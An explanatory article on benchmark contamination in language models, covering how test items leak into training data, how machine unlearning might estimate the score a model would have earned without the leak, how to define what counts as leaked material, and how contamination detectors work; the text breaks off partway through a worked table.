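# Using unlearning to estimate what a model would have scored without seeing the benchmark

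## The score a model would have earned without the leak

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with an answer or scoring rule, and developers report the share a model gets right as evidence of what it can do. If the training data contained some of those items, part of the score may come from recall. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training. A possible remedy for contamination is to use unlearning to remove the benchmark's influence, test the model again, and treat the new score as what the model would have earned without the leak. Whether the new score is a sound estimate of this is an open question, and it matters in practice because developers also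 use benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack.

### What a score should show, and how items leak

A high score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, matters mainly because people take it as a sign of knowledge that would carry over to questions outside the set. Psychologists, who often measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality, call the soundness of this kind of inference construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models and examines whether each benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. A test can fail by leaving out part of the ability. It can also fail, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes, when a factor irrelevant to the ability affects the score, and recall of leaked items is such a factor.

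Benchmark items can leak into training data without anyone cheating. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) list the common routes. Web crawlers pick up the repository files that hold a benchmark. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat its problems, as do some question-and-answer datasets that developers use to train assistants. Some practitioners also include the items deliberately to raise their leaderboard rank.

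*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, traced a few of these routes. An educational website had copied a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations, and its pages entered the web corpus used to train OLMo-2, a model with public training data. HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, takes many of its passages from the how-to site WikiHow, so a model can learn the text without seeing the benchmark itself. Quality filtering can make training on leaked items more likely. The Gaperon team hid 35 benchmark items among roughly 100,000 web documents and ranked all of them with the classifiers that developers use to select good training text. The classifier used for OLMo-2 put every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5 percent. A developer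 who keeps only the top 5 percent raises the chance of training on a leaked item about twentyfold. The classifier probably ranked these items highly because it had learned to favor short questions with direct answers and brief reasoning, a format that exam questions share.

### Why recall raises the score

The simplest way a leak can raise a score is that the model reproduces the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, the raw models from which developers build assistants, by giving each one a test question and letting it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order, each with its reference solution, although none of that text was in the prompt. One of them even kept the typo "examble" from the original.

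A model can also benefit from a leak without reciting anything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The company's GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning drew on the project's release notes, where that parameter appears. OpenAI compares this to students who see the exam problems in advance and do better than those who haven't, even if they haven't memorized the answers.

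*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of recall separately from ability. Singh constructed 2,048 coding tasks with four options each, where the correct option depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of a model separately on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so that every task had one copy with the fact and one without. The copies without it scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the task was in SQL or Python, and a gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. These figures describe items on which an unexposed model can only guess. On an ordinary benchmark, the model could have worked out some of the leaked answers anyway, and this overlap between recall and ability causes most of the difficulty in correcting a score.

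### The counterfactual score

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model memorized each correct answer and what it would have answered otherwise. A detector estimates only whether an item was in the training data. To know how the leak changed the score, an evaluator has to compare a training run with the leak to one without it.

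Let *D* be the training data and *B* the benchmark material inside it. Write *D∖B* for the training data with that material taken out, and *S(X)* for the benchmark score of a model trained on *X*. The counterfactual score is *S(D∖B)*, and the inflation, in percentage points, is

*inflation = S(D) − S(D∖B)*

The runs with and without *B* should otherwise be identical, including the model's design, the remaining data and the training procedure. The model trained without *B* is the retrained reference. Training involves randomness, so even models trained on identical data will differ on some items, and a single reference gives only a noisy estimate of the counterfactual score.

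*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that comes close to this contrast. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 ordinary examples, and separately fine-tuned the same original model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The clean model averaged 42.47% and the contaminated one 53.27%, an inflation of 10.8 points. The gap varied widely between benchmarks. It was 18 points on the AIME25 mathematics competition, but on another competition, AMC23, both models scored 77.5%. The clean model also trained on 5,000 more ordinary examples, so the 10.8 points only approximate inflation as defined here.

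Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which 30 leaked. A contaminated model answers all 30 leaked items and 30 of the other 70 correctly, so it scores 60%. If it had been trained without the leak, it would have answered only 15 of the 30 correctly, along with the same 30 of the 70. Its counterfactual score is therefore 45%, and the inflation is 15 points. The inflation comes entirely from the 15 leaked items that the model answered correctly through recall and would otherwise have got wrong. It can't be detected from the total score alone, because a more capable model trained without the leak could also score 60%.

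An evaluator who knew which items had leaked could drop them and score the rest. Here that gives 30 out of 70, or 43%, which is close to the truth, but only because the leaked items were about as hard as the others. If they had been much harder, so that the model could solve only 3 of the 30 without the leak, the counterfactual score would be 33%, but this method would still give 43%. The evaluator could instead keep all 100 items and mark the leaked ones wrong, which gives 30%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this the "Anti-Hack score", and by this measure ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from 100% to 3.66% on HumanEval. This method also removes credit for leaked items the model could have solved anyway, so 3.66% is better read as a lower bound on the counterfactual score than as an estimate of it. It is a lower bound only if the search for leaked items found them all.

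### What unlearning promises

Unlearning starts from a division of the training data. The forget set is the data whose influence the method should remove, and the retain set is the data on which behavior should stay the same. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should apply only where a precise standard goes with it: after unlearning, the model should be indistinguishable, at least approximately, from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. With *F* for the forget set, the standard reads

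*Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D∖F)*

Training is partly random, so ≈ means that the two sides could produce a similar range of models, not that the weights are identical. An exact match is rarely possible for large models, so researchers choose a measure of distance and a tolerance. They can compare the models' weights or only their outputs, and comparing outputs is enough for scoring a benchmark.

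If the forget set *F* is the benchmark material *B*, the right-hand side of the standard becomes the retrained reference, the model whose score the evaluator wants. A method that met the standard would therefore give the counterfactual score without a second training run. The score that the contaminated model earns after unlearning is the unlearned baseline, and its accuracy as an estimate depends on how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained reference.

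The goal here is to match a reference, so a lower score on the forget set is not always better, as Yoon and colleagues point out. A retrained model may still answer some of the questions correctly, because it can reason or because the same facts appear in other documents. A model that refuses every question in the forget set has therefore moved away from the reference.

Most research on unlearning had other purposes, for which this distinction matters less. Some was motivated by privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted, and some by copyright holders' lawsuits over the use of their books and articles. Other work tries to remove hazardous knowledge, and measures success by falling accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. A developer who wants a model to be useless to a would-be poisoner doesn't mind if it fails more questions than a retrained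 one would, but an evaluator would then underestimate the model's ability. Methods from that literature may therefore tend to remove too much.

Researchers were slow to connect unlearning with benchmarks. *Automated Program Repair* (Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) mentioned unlearning when discussing how to decontaminate benchmarks, but noted that unlearning research was mainly concerned with security and privacy. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) listed it as a direction for future work, while raising doubts about whether current model architectures permit real erasure. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) explicitly aimed to recover from the contaminated model the output probabilities that an uncontaminated model would have given for each item.

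Unlearning has three rivals for the same number:

- Retraining produces the reference itself, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did by training pairs of models alike except for test sets and other texts inserted into the data of one.
- Unlearning edits the weights of the contaminated model and then runs the benchmark again.
- Blocking recall at test time leaves the weights alone and interferes while the model answers. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, do so by slightly perturbing the numbers that represent each question inside the model.
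- Statistical correction does not touch the model. It adjusts the reported score, using estimates of which items the model memorized and how it would otherwise have done on them.

### Recall left in, ability taken out

Each of these estimates comes out too high if the treatment leaves some recall in the model, and too low if it removes ability along with the recall. Two measurements help detect these errors. Residual contamination, a term from Sun and colleagues, is the absolute accuracy gap between the treated model and the retrained reference, measured here on leaked items. Clean-item loss is the drop in accuracy that the treatment causes on items the model never saw, and it should be zero. The table continues the example of the invented benchmark with four possible outcomes of a treatment.

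| Model | Leaked items right (of 30) | Other items right (of 70) | Score | Residual contamination (points) | Clean-item loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, untreated | 30 | 30 | 60% | 50 | 0 |
| Retrained reference | 15 | 30 | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Treated: recall left in | 24 | 30 | 54% | 30 | 0 |
| Treated: ability lost on leaked items | 6 | 30 | 36% | 30 | 0 |
| Treated: ability lost on other items | 15 | 21 | 36% | 0 | 13 |
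| Treated: both errors at once | 22 | 23 | 45% | 23 | 10 |

Residual contamination doesn't show whether the treated model scored above or below the reference. The gap is 30 points whether a treatment leaves nine recalled answers in place or destroys nine answers within the model's ability. The total score can also mislead. If a treatment makes both errors, the treated model scores exactly 45% but differs from the reference on at least 14 items. Sun and colleagues object to judging treatments by overall accuracy because two models can reach the same accuracy by answering entirely different questions correctly.

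In practice, a correction can leave the score too high or push it too low, and sometimes the same method does both. Chai and colleagues tested an earlier technique called TED, which corrects a model's answers by sampling it repeatedly. They used a Mistral model that they had contaminated themselves and could compare with a clean twin. On leaked items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the clean twin scored 28.7% and the contaminated model 97.6%. TED lowered the score only to 53.5%, so a good deal of recall remained. On leaked MMLU items, the clean twin scored 45.1%, the contaminated model 89.2%, and the treated model 22.4%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Without the clean twin, an evaluator would have seen two large drops and could not have known that the first was too small and the second too large.

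For a leaderboard, leftover recall of the benchmark is usually the greater worry, because it inflates the estimated score. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is a baseline that has lost real ability, because its low score can make a hazardous model look safe.

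## Deciding what the baseline should leave out

The counterfactual score is the score of a model trained on *D∖B*, so it depends on what the evaluator counts as benchmark material, *B*. This could be only the test items, or it could also include translations of them, forum threads that solve them, the textbook they came from, or every similar exercise on the web. Each choice gives a different training set and retrained reference, and usually a different score. The evaluator has to choose before any unlearning, because anyone who chooses after seeing the scores can pick the definition that gives the most convenient result.

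### One question under six definitions

The example here is an invented physics item: "A stone falls from rest for 3 seconds. Taking *g* as 10 m/s², how far does it fall?" The options are 15, 30, 45 and 90 meters. The formula *d = ½gt²* gives the answer, 45. The table shows what would go into the forget set under six definitions. From the first row through the row on the domain, each forget set also contains the ones above it.

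| What the baseline leaves out | Added to the forget set | What the model could still learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item | Copies of the question with its options and answer | Rewordings of the question, and all physics teaching |
| Paraphrases and translations | "How far does a rock drop in 3 seconds?" with its answer, or an Arabic version of the item | Threads and articles that work through the problem |
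| Worked solutions and discussions | A forum thread that puts 3 seconds into the formula and gets 45 | The textbook chapter behind the item |
| Source documents | The chapter from which the item's writer adapted it | Other textbooks and exercises on falling bodies |
| Same domain | The benchmark's training split and similar mechanics exercises | Encyclopedia articles and lectures that explain the formula |
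| Everything that gives the answer away | Every statement of the formula, and any rule or table that leads straight to it | Arithmetic, calculus and the definition of acceleration |

Chai and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination. Contamination is exact when the training data contain copies of test items, and semantic when they contain rewordings with the same meaning. It is domain-level when they contain other items from roughly the same distribution, such as another random split of the same benchmark. There is no separate level for solutions, discussions or source documents.

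### Copies, rewordings and translations

If the baseline leaves out only exact items, a high score means that the model can answer the questions without having seen them in that wording. The evaluator removes almost no legitimate learning, since a model can learn physics without seeing copies of the test items. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call removing only the exact items "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior that the examples represent.

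Copies of a benchmark question that omit the answer are a borderline case. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found a school science question about icehouses in a web corpus, with all four options but no marked answer. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, would not call this contamination, because they require a signal about the correct answer to at least one item. But they expect question text alone to improve scores a little by familiarizing the model with the test's subject matter. An evaluator who wants the score of a model that had never seen the questions should remove these copies too.

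The larger problem with leaving out only exact items is that models also learn the answers from altered copies. Palavalli and colleagues sort the alterations into masking, where part of the item is missing, noising, where the wording changes, and augmenting, where someone has added text such as extra answer options. Translation has a similar effect to rewording. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained models on translated test sets and then tested them on the English benchmarks. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test items and then tested them on the English originals. All four improved, and a Mistral model rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. A baseline that left out only the English items would still include this whole gain.

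If the baseline also leaves out paraphrases and translations, a high score means that the model can answer without having seen the question in any wording. How much legitimate learning this removes depends on how broadly paraphrase is defined. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) uses a broad definition, counting a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The paper's search of all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of its pretraining data found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

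One of those MBPP exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is ordinary code that does this in a different way. Most programmers would think it reasonable to learn from such code. If the evaluator removed all of it, the baseline would estimate the score of a model that had missed normal programming practice. Removing only texts that restate the benchmark's question avoids this problem, but leaves in some texts that help the model answer it.

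The definition also has to cover every stage of training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models with and without benchmark data leaked into pretraining and found that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning widened the contaminated model's lead. A forget set drawn only from post-training data would not address the pretraining leak.

### Solutions, discussions and source documents

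*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments, discussion records and text generated by other models can still point to the answer after a developer has deleted the original questions. If these are removed too, a high score means the model needed no help aimed at that particular question. But the evaluator then removes methods along with answers. The forum thread about the stone, for example, reveals the answer, 45 meters, but also shows how to use the formula.

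Yoon and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model must forget a set of synthetic mathematical reasoning examples. The examples may have taught it a general skill, so even if the model then failed those questions, the examples could still be influencing it. By the retraining standard, unlearning should remove the skill too, unless a model retrained without the examples would have learned it elsewhere. For a popular benchmark with thousands of published solutions, the score after unlearning could be a correct counterfactual and still understate what the deployed model can do, because that model has the skill.

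Whether to remove a source document depends on the benchmark. The WikiHow page behind a HellaSwag item is in effect its answer key, so the evaluator has good reason to remove it. The source for the stone question is a textbook chapter, and anyone learning the subject would be expected to study it. A baseline without the chapter measures whether the model picked up the same physics from other books. Overlap with a source can also be harmless. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When Bordt and colleagues compared benchmarks with a web corpus, many of the BoolQ matches came from the passages, which are the same whichever answer is right.

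### The rest of the domain

Researchers disagree about whether other material of the same kind as the benchmark is contamination. Chai and colleagues count it as a level of contamination. Palavalli and colleagues call it prior task understanding and say that training on a benchmark's own training split is clearly legitimate. If the baseline leaves this material out, a high score means that the model can handle a type of question it has never practiced. But leaving it out also removes the practice from which models ordinarily learn to apply what they know. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this material can include the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

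There is some evidence for the permissive view. Palavalli and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small, early language model, on either the test items or an equal amount of other data from the same dataset. On a dialogue-summarization task, overlap with the reference summaries was 27.0 after training on the test items, 26.4 after training on the other data, and 25.8 with neither. Most of that difference was within the variation between runs. Training on the test items helped more clearly on question answering. Larger models memorize more, so seeing the test items may help today's models more.

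Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a more recent model, LLaMA-3-8B, on three copies of each leaked item. They compared it with a matching model that had not been trained on those items, testing both on the leaked items, paraphrases of them, and other items from the same benchmark.

| Test items | MMLU, clean twin | MMLU, contaminated | TruthfulQA, clean twin | TruthfulQA, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
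| Leaked items | 57.6% | 92.1% | 47.4% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrases of leaked items | 56.5% | 90.1% | 46.7% | 98.1% |
| Other items, same benchmark | 54.9% | 66.9% | 45.2% | 92.8% |

The model's score rose almost as much on the paraphrases as on the leaked items, so wording matters little to a model that has memorized the answers. The 48-point gain on other TruthfulQA items is harder to interpret. The model may have learned what sort of option the benchmark marks as correct, which would raise its score without making it more truthful. That possibility is a reason to leave out the benchmark's training split, even if the evaluator keeps the rest of the domain.

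The results for Olmo 3 also support drawing this kind of line. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the training texts that were most similar to items from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, without being duplicates of them. Accuracy started at 66.0% and ended between 65.3% and 68.6%. Training on texts that only shared a topic with the test gave the model no real advantage, so an evaluator who removed everything on the topic would remove legitimate learning and correct little inflation in the score.

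### When one item gives away another

Even an exact forget set is harder to draw up than it looks, because benchmark items are not independent. Bordt and colleagues found that all the common benchmarks they examined contain near-duplicate questions, or questions whose context contains the answer to another. Two items in PiQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, both ask how to close a cabinet, and the answers are "push the door shut" and "shut the door." An item in MMLU and one in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, both rely on the fact that waves transfer energy. To be safe, the researchers removed 4,423 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, although filtering this strictly also removes some that aren't true duplicates.

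Triantafillou and colleagues set out two quantities that make this dependence precise. Let *P(j | X)* be the probability that a model trained on *X* answers item *j* correctly, taken over the randomness of training. Then

*self-influence of i = P(i | D) − P(i | D∖{i})*

*cross-influence of i on j = P(j | D) − P(j | D∖{i})*

Suppose two near-duplicates have both leaked. The model answers the first correctly 90% of the time if it trained on both, 88% if it trained only on the second, and 50% if it trained on neither. The first item's self-influence is only 2 points, but removing both items lowers accuracy on it by 40. An evaluator who removed items one at a time would conclude that there was almost no contamination. Near-duplicates therefore have to go into the forget set together. Missing some of them can be a serious problem, since Triantafillou and colleagues cite work in which methods for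 removing specified examples failed badly when researchers had found only part of the bad data.

Cross-influence also complicates the measurement of damage. Clean-item loss should be zero only if the leak did not help the model on items it never saw. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, with reasoning written by a stronger model. Accuracy rose to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other. A retrained reference would lack both gains, so a treatment that lowered the score on the unseen half could be working as intended. Evaluators should take clean items from a different benchmark, or compare the model's score on the unseen items with a reference model's score.

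How far a leak's effect spreads to unseen items seems to depend on how the leak happens. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a more realistic mix, with four semantic duplicates of each leaked item among 10,000 training examples. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training, and exact copies gave no advantage on unseen items. Bordt and colleagues found no spread after they filtered out near-duplicates. A model that scored over 97% on leaked items got 42.2% on 10,000 others, against 41.9% for a clean model. The results may differ because Bordt and colleagues inserted the items during pretraining, while Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on a much smaller dataset.

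### Removing everything that leads to the answer

The widest definition comes from *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025), which proposes a test of scientific discovery. The evaluator would choose a known result and remove its "forget-closure", everything from which a model could read the result off, including direct statements, paraphrases, intermediate results that imply it, and chains of reasoning that reach it indirectly. The evaluator would then give the model permitted axioms and tools and ask it to derive the result again. A proof checker or hidden software tests would judge the answer.

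For the stone question, the evaluator would remove the formula wherever it appears, along with shortcuts such as multiplying average speed by time. A model that still answered 45 meters would have worked out the law of falling bodies from the definition of acceleration, which is much harder than answering an unseen exam question. But the model would also have lost physics that any model trained without the leak would know, so its score could not be used to estimate what it would have scored without seeing the benchmark. The method also doesn't suit questions about facts that can't be derived, such as the year of a discovery, because a model that had lost every record of the discovery could only guess.

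It is also unclear where the closure ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Scientific claims are linked in the same way. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found that current methods often suppress such claims only superficially.

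Yang ran no experiment, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues later turned the proposal into one in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop revealing 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They then set programming tasks that called for the missing algorithm and let the model run code and revise its attempts. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model, including the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for searching text, which Yang had suggested as a pilot. With step-by-step hints, one model solved the Knuth–Morris–Pratt task in 56% of trials.

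The experiment falls short of the proposal in one respect, because its forget set contained questions about each algorithm but not the supporting ideas. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge probably survived, so they treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to reinvent the algorithms. That bound holds only if the unlearning did no other damage. Gemma-4-12B's score on the AIME25 mathematics competition fell from 82.2% before unlearning to 68.0% on average afterwards, and to 45.6% after it unlearned one text-compression algorithm. Some of its failures to reinvent algorithms may therefore reflect lost mathematical ability. Others may reflect a missing cue, because recovery fell by 23 points on average in a separate test where the researchers left the weights unchanged but stopped models from writing an algorithm's name.

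## Detecting which items the model has seen

A definition of contamination specifies what kind of text belongs in the forget set, but an evaluator also needs to know which benchmark items the model trained on. Detectors estimate this by searching the training data or by checking the model's behavior for signs of exposure. Only overlap search and probability scores classify individual items, so an evaluator who builds the forget set item by item needs one of these two methods.

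| Detector | Sign of exposure | Access needed | Verdict applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | The item and the training data share a run of words | Training data | Each item |
| Loss and Min-K% | The model finds the item's text unusually predictable | Token probabilities | Each item |
| Order test | The published order of items is more probable than shuffled orders | Token probabilities | Whole benchmark |
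| Reference benchmark | The model does worse on a similar benchmark it has not seen | Answers only | Whole benchmark |
| In-context examples | Other items from the benchmark lower the model's confidence | Token probabilities, or single output tokens | Whole benchmark |
| Canary string | A unique marker appears in the data or is probable to the model | Training data or token probabilities | The file that carried the marker |

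### Searching the training data

An evaluator who has the training data can look for the items directly. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Write *G(x)* for the set of 13-word runs in a text *x*. The evaluator flags item *i* if

*G(i) ∩ G(D) ≠ ∅*

that is, if the item and the training data share at least one run of 13 words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) traces this rule to GPT-3, and also applies a near-duplicate criterion from Llama 2, set at 80%. Developers use the same comparison to clean their data before training. The pipeline in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus translated into 36 languages, puts benchmarks and documents into a common format, extracts n-grams from both, and removes whatever matches.

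Overlap searches show that leaks are common but very uneven. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* finds text from 28.4% of MMLU's items in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, and from 13.2% in the Pile, an older collection. For GSM8K, the share was 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3% in three consecutive 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so a developer's exposure can depend on which snapshot they downloaded. These figures describe corpora, which a developer may filter further. Contributors submit only the question field of a question-answering benchmark, so a match need not include the answer. For one model, Llama 2, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU.

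N-gram search misses most reworded items. Of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data, the 13-word rule removed 6.09% for CodeForces and 0.10% for MBPP, and all the standard filters together removed only 10.87% and 0.57%. The researchers found the duplicates by converting each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and having a language model judge the closest matches. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end processors, and the judge still missed some duplicates that human readers caught. Developers' checks can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, until Olmo 3's developers corrected the error.

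Few evaluators can search a model's training data for benchmark items. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the developers of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed their training data.

### Loss and Min-K%

Without the data, an evaluator can examine the probabilities that the model assigns to an item's text. A language model gives each token, a word or part of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the training text, so items the model has seen should be more predictable to it. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, the loss is

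*loss(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)*

and a low loss suggests exposure. The difficulty is that plain, formulaic text also has a low loss. Min-K% tries to avoid this by averaging over only the least predictable tokens:

*Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t in E*

where *E* is the K% of tokens with the lowest probability. In the question about the falling stone, a model that has never seen the item can't know that the stone falls for 3 seconds rather than 4 or 5, so "3" is likely to be one of these tokens. Repeated training on the item makes the "3" more probable and raises the score. A later version, Min-K%++, also normalizes the token probabilities.

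Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen leaked item above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Hubble models allow a fair test because Wei and colleagues chose at random which MMLU items to insert into the training data and how many times. The table gives results for the model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column is calculated from the Min-K%++ AUC, assuming that the scores of leaked and unseen items follow normal curves of equal spread and that the evaluator accepts wrongly flagging 10% of unseen items.

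| Copies of each leaked item | AUC, loss | AUC, Min-K%++ | Leaked items caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 83% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% |

Detection is close to chance for items that appeared once and nearly perfect for items that appeared 64 times. Yet a single copy can raise a score. Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens became more accurate on HellaSwag and PiQA items after one exposure.

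If the evaluator includes only flagged items in the forget set, it will consist mainly of heavily repeated ones. The model will keep whatever recall it has of the other items it saw, so the unlearned baseline will be too high. Lowering the detection threshold catches more of those items but also adds many that the model never saw. Unlearning these could destroy real ability and make the baseline too low. The evaluator can't use duplication counts to choose the threshold, because anyone who knew how often each item appeared would not need the detector.

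### Judging the benchmark as a whole

Several methods avoid the weakness of single-item scores by pooling evidence across a benchmark. One uses the order of the items. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the benchmark file should assign the published order no higher probability than a random shuffle. For such a model, the published order would be more probable than all of 99 random shuffles only 1 time in 100. Fu and colleagues point out that the premise that all orders are equally likely may not hold for coding and reasoning tasks. The test also can't detect items that leaked separately, since the model never saw them in sequence.

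An evaluator who can see only the model's answers can compare its score on the original benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark, *D′*, that resembles the original but is new to the model. For example, *D′* might contain the same mathematics problems with different numbers. If the two benchmarks are equally hard, a much higher score on the original suggests contamination. ConStat, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists among representative detectors, makes this kind of comparison and uses other models to adjust for differences in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 70% on the original and 55% on the reference, while comparable models score 5 points lower on the reference than on the original. Difficulty then explains 5 of the 15 points, and contamination could explain the other 10. If the comparison models had also trained on the original, however, the evaluator would mistake some of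 the inflation in their scores for a difference in difficulty.

A newer method puts other items from the benchmark in the prompt. Examples from an unfamiliar benchmark usually help a model predict the next item, because they show its style and format. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the examples tell it little and can disrupt its recall. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, turned this into a detector called CoDeC. For each item *x* and a few other items *C* from the same benchmark, the evaluator computes

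*Δ(x) = log p(x | C) − log p(x)*

using the average log-probability per token. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. In tests on 13 models with known training data, this score separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, and about 100 items were enough for a stable result.

That AUC measures how well CoDeC ranks datasets, not individual items. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, since closely related material can produce the same effect. An evaluator could use CoDeC to identify a benchmark that needs attention, but not to choose which of its items to put in the forget set.

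CoDeC needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold from users of commercial models. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to use only output text. The method asks the model for the next token at selected positions in a document, with and without context, and records whether the context turned a wrong guess into a right one or the reverse. Only about 10% of positions change, so the method chooses 16 positions per document where the document and the context share wording. Auditing 100 documents takes 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.952, close to CoDeC's 0.961.

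A benchmark's creators can also make detection easier by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file. If the string turns up in a corpus, or a model assigns it a much higher probability than a similar random string, the file was probably in the training data. But someone who copies a question into a forum or translates it is unlikely to include the string, so its absence is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the benchmark's questions.

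### Do the detectors' assumptions hold?

Each of these methods assumes something about how exposure changes a model. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and sorted the assumptions into eight categories. One is that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has seen, and another is that it can complete that text word for word. Their own experiments and earlier work showed that six of the eight can fail. The other two depended on conditions too specific for them to test easily.

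Their experiments tested three assumptions: that seen text is more probable, that the model has memorized its tokens, and that the model is more certain about how to continue it. The researchers took up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from the same source, so the two groups differed mainly in whether the model had seen them. For pretraining data, the average AUCs they highlight ranged from 0.49 to 0.53. The researchers suggest that during pretraining, models mostly learn the general patterns of their data rather than individual texts. Results for fine-tuning data varied much more, and one measure reached an AUC of 0.994 on a medical dataset. A fine-tuning set is far smaller, and the model may train on it several times, which probably makes memorization easier.

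When Fu and colleagues drew the seen and unseen texts from different sources, the AUC could be very high or very low, depending on which source was more predictable. Both teams that developed the in-context methods took most of their unseen data from after the models' training cutoff, so their detectors might partly distinguish old text from new. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that a difference in subject matter would not easily explain why relevant context makes predictions worse. Their argument is reasonable, but a test with randomly inserted benchmarks, as in Hubble, would be more convincing.

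### Filtering and rescoring

The simplest way to use a detector is to drop the items it flags and score the model on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, of which 150 leaked. The model correctly answers 95% of the leaked items and 45% of the clean ones, so its raw score is 60%. The detector flags 80% of the leaked items and 10% of the clean ones.

| | Leaked | Clean | Total | Correct | Score |
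|---|---|---|---|---|---|
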